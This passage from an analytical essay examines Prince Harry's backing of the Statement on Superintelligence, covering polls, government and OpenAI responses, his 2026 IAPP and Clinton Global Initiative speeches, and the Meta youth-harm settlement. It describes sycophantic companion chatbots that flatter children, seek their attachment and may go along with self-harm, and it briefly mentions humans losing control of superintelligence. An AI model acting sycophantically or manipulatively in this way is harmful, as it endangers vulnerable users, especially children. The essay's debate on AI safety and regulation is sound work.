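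The press release also equated the 5% with support for "unregulated development", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the poll. In a separate question about possible approaches, 39% of the respondents who knew least about AI's abilities supported unrestricted development. That group was 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone made up nearly 6% of all respondents. People could also support several approaches. Regulating AI "like software", which is close to what Ball recommends, made the top three, ahead of the immediate pause.

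Polls by other organisations confirm that Americans are uneasy about AI and want rules for it, but they don't measure support for a prohibition. Bloomberg cites a Gallup poll in which 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans and independents favoured rules for AI safety and security. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI, and a slight majority said it was developing faster than they had expected. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, just before the Statement, found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits.

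Poll results depend heavily on how the question describes the danger. In FLI's poll, 66% called potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. In a March 2025 YouGov poll, 37% said they were concerned that AI could end the human race. Many people evidently agree that extinction would be a good reason to stop without worrying much that it will happen. In the advocacy group Demand Progress's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% agreed that AI could soon have dangerous uses, but the question gave biological weapons and blackmail as examples.

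Bryson Gillette also asked whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety. University researchers and international bodies ranked highest, and one person in five trusted nobody. Social media and traditional news were among people's main sources of information about AI. Celebrities may therefore be better at getting the subject into the news than at vouching for what scientists say about it. The Wisconsin researchers found that AI itself did not divide Americans by party but that trust in scientists did, which is an argument for recruiting messengers like Bannon as well as professors. None of these findings measures persuasion, and testing whether Harry's name changes minds would require showing the Statement to some people with it and to others without it, then comparing their answers. Since FLI finished its poll before publishing the Statement, the results can't reflect any influence the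 couple had.

### Governments and AI companies

The Trump administration was hostile to the Statement's premise. Transformer reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI. A week before the launch, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the AI company Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter, although it concerned only superintelligence. Semafor noted growing unease about AI among some of Trump's keenest supporters, including Bannon, but these supporters did not make policy.

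In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. The pause goes well beyond the Statement. The title of Reason's report, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), echoes Ball's warning that any legal definition would be too broad.

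No notable figure from the leading AI companies had signed the Statement, according to Engadget. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only once they have shown adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposal resembles the Statement's first condition, but it would let development continue up to each limit, whereas FLI wants a prohibition first.

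On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, though he did not propose a ban. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

Sanders is the closest link between these proposals and the Statement, because Tegmark mentioned him alongside Bannon when explaining to Ball why people had signed. That does not show that the Statement led to the bill, and there is no evidence that Harry or Meghan had a part in any of the three proposals. Even when Harry himself called for a slowdown in September 2026, *Prince Harry calls AI the 'ultimate sycophant'* (Tanno, 2026) described him as joining calls that others had already made.

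## How Harry's case against social media connects to his case on AI

Harry gave two widely reported speeches on technology in 2026, and in both he treated AI mainly as the successor to social media. In the published accounts, he mentions neither the Statement nor superintelligence. Reporters quote only parts of a speech, so he may have referred to them in passing, but he evidently didn't make them a theme.

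### The March keynote to privacy professionals

On 31 March 2026 Harry spoke in Washington at a summit of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), whose members work on data protection and AI governance. He was due to give his views on whether the digital world is "breaking or bridging society", according to the programme, IAPP's *Closing General Session* (2026). Hughes, Dinzeo and colleagues (2026), in *IAPP Global Summit puts focus on technology’s human cost*, highlighted his claim that public trust in technology is "broken".

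Harry talked mostly about privacy and social media, and only briefly about AI. His main point about AI, quoted in *Prince Harry opens up on the 'personal cost' of his battles* (Nanan-Sen, 2026), was that for twenty years "we built digital systems first and governed them later", and that AI offered "a rare opportunity to reverse that sequence". He wanted companies to build accountability, privacy and safety into AI before it did any damage. He rejected the claim that rules hold back innovation, pointing to aviation, medicine and finance, which in his view thrived because people could trust them.

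*Leading with Humanity in a Digital World* (2026), a summary from The Office of Prince Harry & Meghan, gives the same account and adds that Harry asked the audience to demand business models better aligned with "human outcomes".

All of this assumes that companies will go on building AI. The comparison with aviation also suits chatbots better than superintelligence. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers then fixed the faults. Companies can improve a chatbot in the same way, although the first families affected suffer terribly. But Harry warned in his note with the Statement that with AI there would be no second chance.

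He was more combative in an on-stage interview. He called innovation "a shield" that powerful companies use to avoid changing their business models, according to Duball's *At IAPP Global Summit 2026, Prince Harry hails digital governance pros* (2026). He argued that companies encourage public debate for the same reason, because "when things are publicly debated, nothing ever actually happens". This seems at odds with the Statement, whose signatories want strong public buy-in before anyone builds superintelligence, since the public can hardly give it without a debate. But Harry was objecting to companies gaining from delay. Social media companies keep selling their products during the debate, whereas the Statement's prohibition would make AI developers wait until it was over.

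### The September speech at the Clinton Global Initiative

Harry returned to CGI in New York on 23 September 2026, two years after his speech there about social media. AP's *Prince Harry warns AI chatbots can be more dangerous than social media* (2026) reports that he told the meeting companion chatbots are even more dangerous to the young than social media because the technology is "more persuasive, more intimate, and more powerful". "It doesn't just want your attention; it wants your attachment," he said. He described "the ultimate sycophant", a machine that remembers a child, claims to understand the child and becomes the child's confidant.

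AI researchers use "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. A social media feed mostly holds people's attention by selecting posts that others have written, while a companion chatbot writes its replies for one person. A sycophantic chatbot may go along with whatever that person proposes, which is especially risky for a child who is thinking about self-harm and needs somebody to disagree. Attention and attachment are harder to separate commercially, since a child who is attached to a chatbot will also spend more time with it.

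Neither AP nor Tanno reports any study supporting the claim that chatbots are more dangerous than social media. The claim could mean that an hour with a chatbot does more harm than an hour on Instagram, or that chatbots do more harm in total, which would also depend on how many children use each. The Character.AI test that the couple cited in 2025 can't show whether either is true, because the researchers didn't compare chatbots with social media.

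Tanno reports that Harry also called for a slowdown in AI development and for innovation centred on trust and safety. He said that even people building AI were warning about what happens "if capability outruns safety and human control". This is the closest he came to the subject of the Statement in the published accounts of the two speeches.

Meghan's public remarks on AI in 2026 came mainly in joint statements. That summer, the couple defended a Minnesota deepfake law that bans "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. Elon Musk's company xAI argued that the ban violated the First Amendment, but a federal judge refused to block it while the case continued, according to TechRadar's *'Can we all agree technology should not enable predators to target children?'*. In May, Meghan had met officials and campaigners through the World Health Organization. The Office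 of Prince Harry & Meghan's *A Shared Responsibility* (2026) concludes from those meetings that developers should design safety into new systems from the start, but it doesn't quote her on AI.

### The lawsuits and the Meta settlement

At CGI Harry cited a lawsuit that partly blames chatbots for the deaths of teenagers. He said the teenagers had turned to chatbots with questions that "no child should have been left alone to ask". Tanno does not name the case. The lawsuits that Character.AI settled in 2026 don't prove that a chatbot contributed to a death either, since settlements normally leave that question open. It is hard to establish because suicide usually has several causes.

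Families suing social media companies have got further. In March 2026, a California jury found that Meta's and Google's failure to warn users was a substantial factor in harming a plaintiff named Kaley, according to The Office of Prince Harry & Meghan's *Parents Win Over Platforms*. Coast FM's *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark social media trial* reports that both companies said they would appeal. Harry therefore had a verdict to support his case against social media, while the claims in the chatbot lawsuit he cited were still allegations.

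The settlement Harry referred to at CGI was probably Meta's. On 26 August 2026, the California Attorney General and 50 counterparts announced an agreement, subject to court approval, over claims that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to drive compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. A trial involving 29 states was then in its second week.

Reports put the most Meta could pay at $17.1 billion or $18 billion. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) splits the lower figure into at least $12.1 billion over ten years and another $5 billion if other large social media companies adopt similar protections. The guaranteed $12.1 billion averages about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Newsday, 2026).

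Harry and Meghan accused Meta of paying a $17 billion settlement to avoid another verdict. Their statement, quoted in The News International's *Meghan Markle, Prince Harry release their first bombshell statement* (2026), cited reports that Meta would earn the money back "in profit in the next 30 days". At that rate, Meta's annual profit would exceed its entire 2025 revenue, so the claim can't be right unless its profits have grown enormously. Meta's 2025 revenue averaged about $16.5 billion every 30 days, so the reports or the couple probably confused revenue with profit. Their broader point that Meta can easily afford the settlement still holds.

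Meta also agreed to change its products. The Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms* lists a night-time block for teenagers, no notifications during school hours, hidden like counts and an age-checking system, with annual outside testing. Parents can override the block and the default settings. Archewell had wanted design changes like these since 2023, though the override leaves part of the responsibility with families.

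Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026) calls the deal proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". The privacy group EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue and that the data practices behind the harm need more work. Both can be right, because the threat of a large penalty changed the product, but only after years of harm.

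### Which premises support a prohibition

Harry has not publicly explained how his case against social media leads to a prohibition on superintelligence, nor have the reporters who covered his speeches. The table is therefore a reconstruction from his speeches, his note and the Statement's preamble.

| Premise | In the case against social media | In the case on AI | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
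| Companies profit from the risk | Platforms earn money from compulsive use | Chatbots encourage attachment, and developers race for an advantage | Binding rules, because companies won't restrain themselves |
| Products outpace rules | Governments acted after about twenty years | AI is moving too fast for researchers to keep up | Safety requirements before release, or a slowdown |
| Companies blame families | Companies fault parents for poor supervision | Harry makes the same complaint about chatbots | Legal liability and safer design |
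| Humans could lose control | No equivalent | The preamble, and one remark at CGI | A prohibition |
| Humanity could die out | No equivalent | The preamble | A prohibition |
| Nobody could repair the harm | True of each child's death, but not of society | Harry's note | A prohibition |

Blame is the most personal part of Harry's argument. At IAPP he complained that people attribute the harm to "a parenting failure", and at CGI he said that chatbots are meant to "find you, hook you, exploit you, break and then blame you". Shifting blame onto parents and users is a good reason to make companies liable for their products. The argument doesn't apply to superintelligence, because nobody would blame parents if a company lost control of a superintelligent system.

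The profit premise carries over to AI, but it explains less about AI companies. Social media executives can profit from a harmful product while other people's children suffer, but an executive who lost control of a superintelligence would be in as much danger as everybody else. Greed doesn't by itself explain why anyone would risk their own life, so Harry would need something like the argument of FLI's Max Tegmark that each company fears a competitor will overtake it.

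The fact that products change faster than rules could justify almost any kind of regulation, such as licensing chatbots, testing them before release or funding more inspectors. But it isn't enough on its own to justify forbidding a whole line of research.

A prohibition needs a stronger argument, namely that a mistake could permanently harm society as a whole and that nobody yet knows how to build the system safely. The danger also has to begin during development, or a ban on sales would be enough. Human extinction would count as permanent harm, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because people who had permanently lost control of their future couldn't fix the mistake either.

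Harry raises permanence in his note and touches on control in his remark at CGI. In the published accounts, he doesn't argue that building a superintelligence would be dangerous even if nobody released it, or that existing safety methods would fail. He has to rely on the scientists who signed with him for those claims. That is reasonable for someone with no training in AI, but it means his experience with social media isn't enough to support the argument on its own.

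The harms are also permanent in different ways. The parents in Archewell's network can't undo their children's deaths, but those losses led to trials, a settlement and new product settings that may protect other children. A disaster with superintelligence might leave no chance to make such corrections. Someone who has watched society take twenty years to correct social media could well conclude that it shouldn't wait to correct superintelligence until after it does harm. This is the strongest link between Harry's two arguments, although he hasn't spelled it out.

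Harry's concern about consent also connects to the Statement's demand for public buy-in. At IAPP he said that in systems built to extract data, "consent becomes a formality, not a safeguard", and that young people had never had a real option of privacy. FLI's Anthony Aguirre similarly complained that nobody had consulted the public about superintelligence. An argument based on consent can support a prohibition even if the technology turns out to be safe, but only for people who think the public should have a veto over it.

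### Why "bans" were an incomplete remedy

At CGI, Harry said that families and experts had "finally shaken institutions awake" to the harm technology can do, but that "bans, settlements and payouts are incomplete remedies." Eleven months earlier, he had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

He almost certainly meant bans on children using social media. Tanno reports that he praised worldwide progress in restricting children's access before warning that technology was moving on. Clyde & Co's *Meta’s Multi-State Social Media Addiction Settlement* (2026) notes that Britain was planning a social media ban for under-16s, and Australia already had one. Such a ban keeps children off a product for a few years without making the product safer, and a child who can't open Instagram may turn to a chatbot.

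The Statement's prohibition would apply to developers and take effect before superintelligence existed. Harry can consistently support it while thinking age limits don't go far enough. His support for the Minnesota law also shows he doesn't object to banning a type of AI product outright. But his word "incomplete" also describes the Statement, because prohibiting superintelligence would leave every companion chatbot on the market.

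### A slowdown and a prohibition

A slowdown is weaker than the Statement's prohibition in one respect, since a company that slows down may still build superintelligence eventually. But Harry's slowdown, as Tanno describes it, is also broader, because it applies to AI development in general, while the Statement calls for prohibiting only superintelligence. Someone could want both, and nothing in the accounts suggests that Harry had changed his mind about the prohibition.

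We can't infer much from the word "slowdown", because it is Tanno's paraphrase and AP's report of the speech doesn't mention one. The coverage doesn't specify a length, a threshold or who would enforce it. Other speakers at the meeting were more specific about control. According to AP, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman supported a proposal to ensure developers can shut their systems down, and Hillary Clinton wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to discuss international agreements on AI risk.

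The audience may explain much of the difference. At IAPP, Harry asked privacy professionals to get safeguards into AI systems, which is close to their job. His CGI speech, according to AsiaOne's *Prince Harry warns that AI chatbots may be more dangerous* (2026), was part of a programme on support for women and children, and he concentrated on the chatbots that children already use. Neither event required a speech about superintelligence, though a campaigner who considered it the most urgent danger would probably have raised it.
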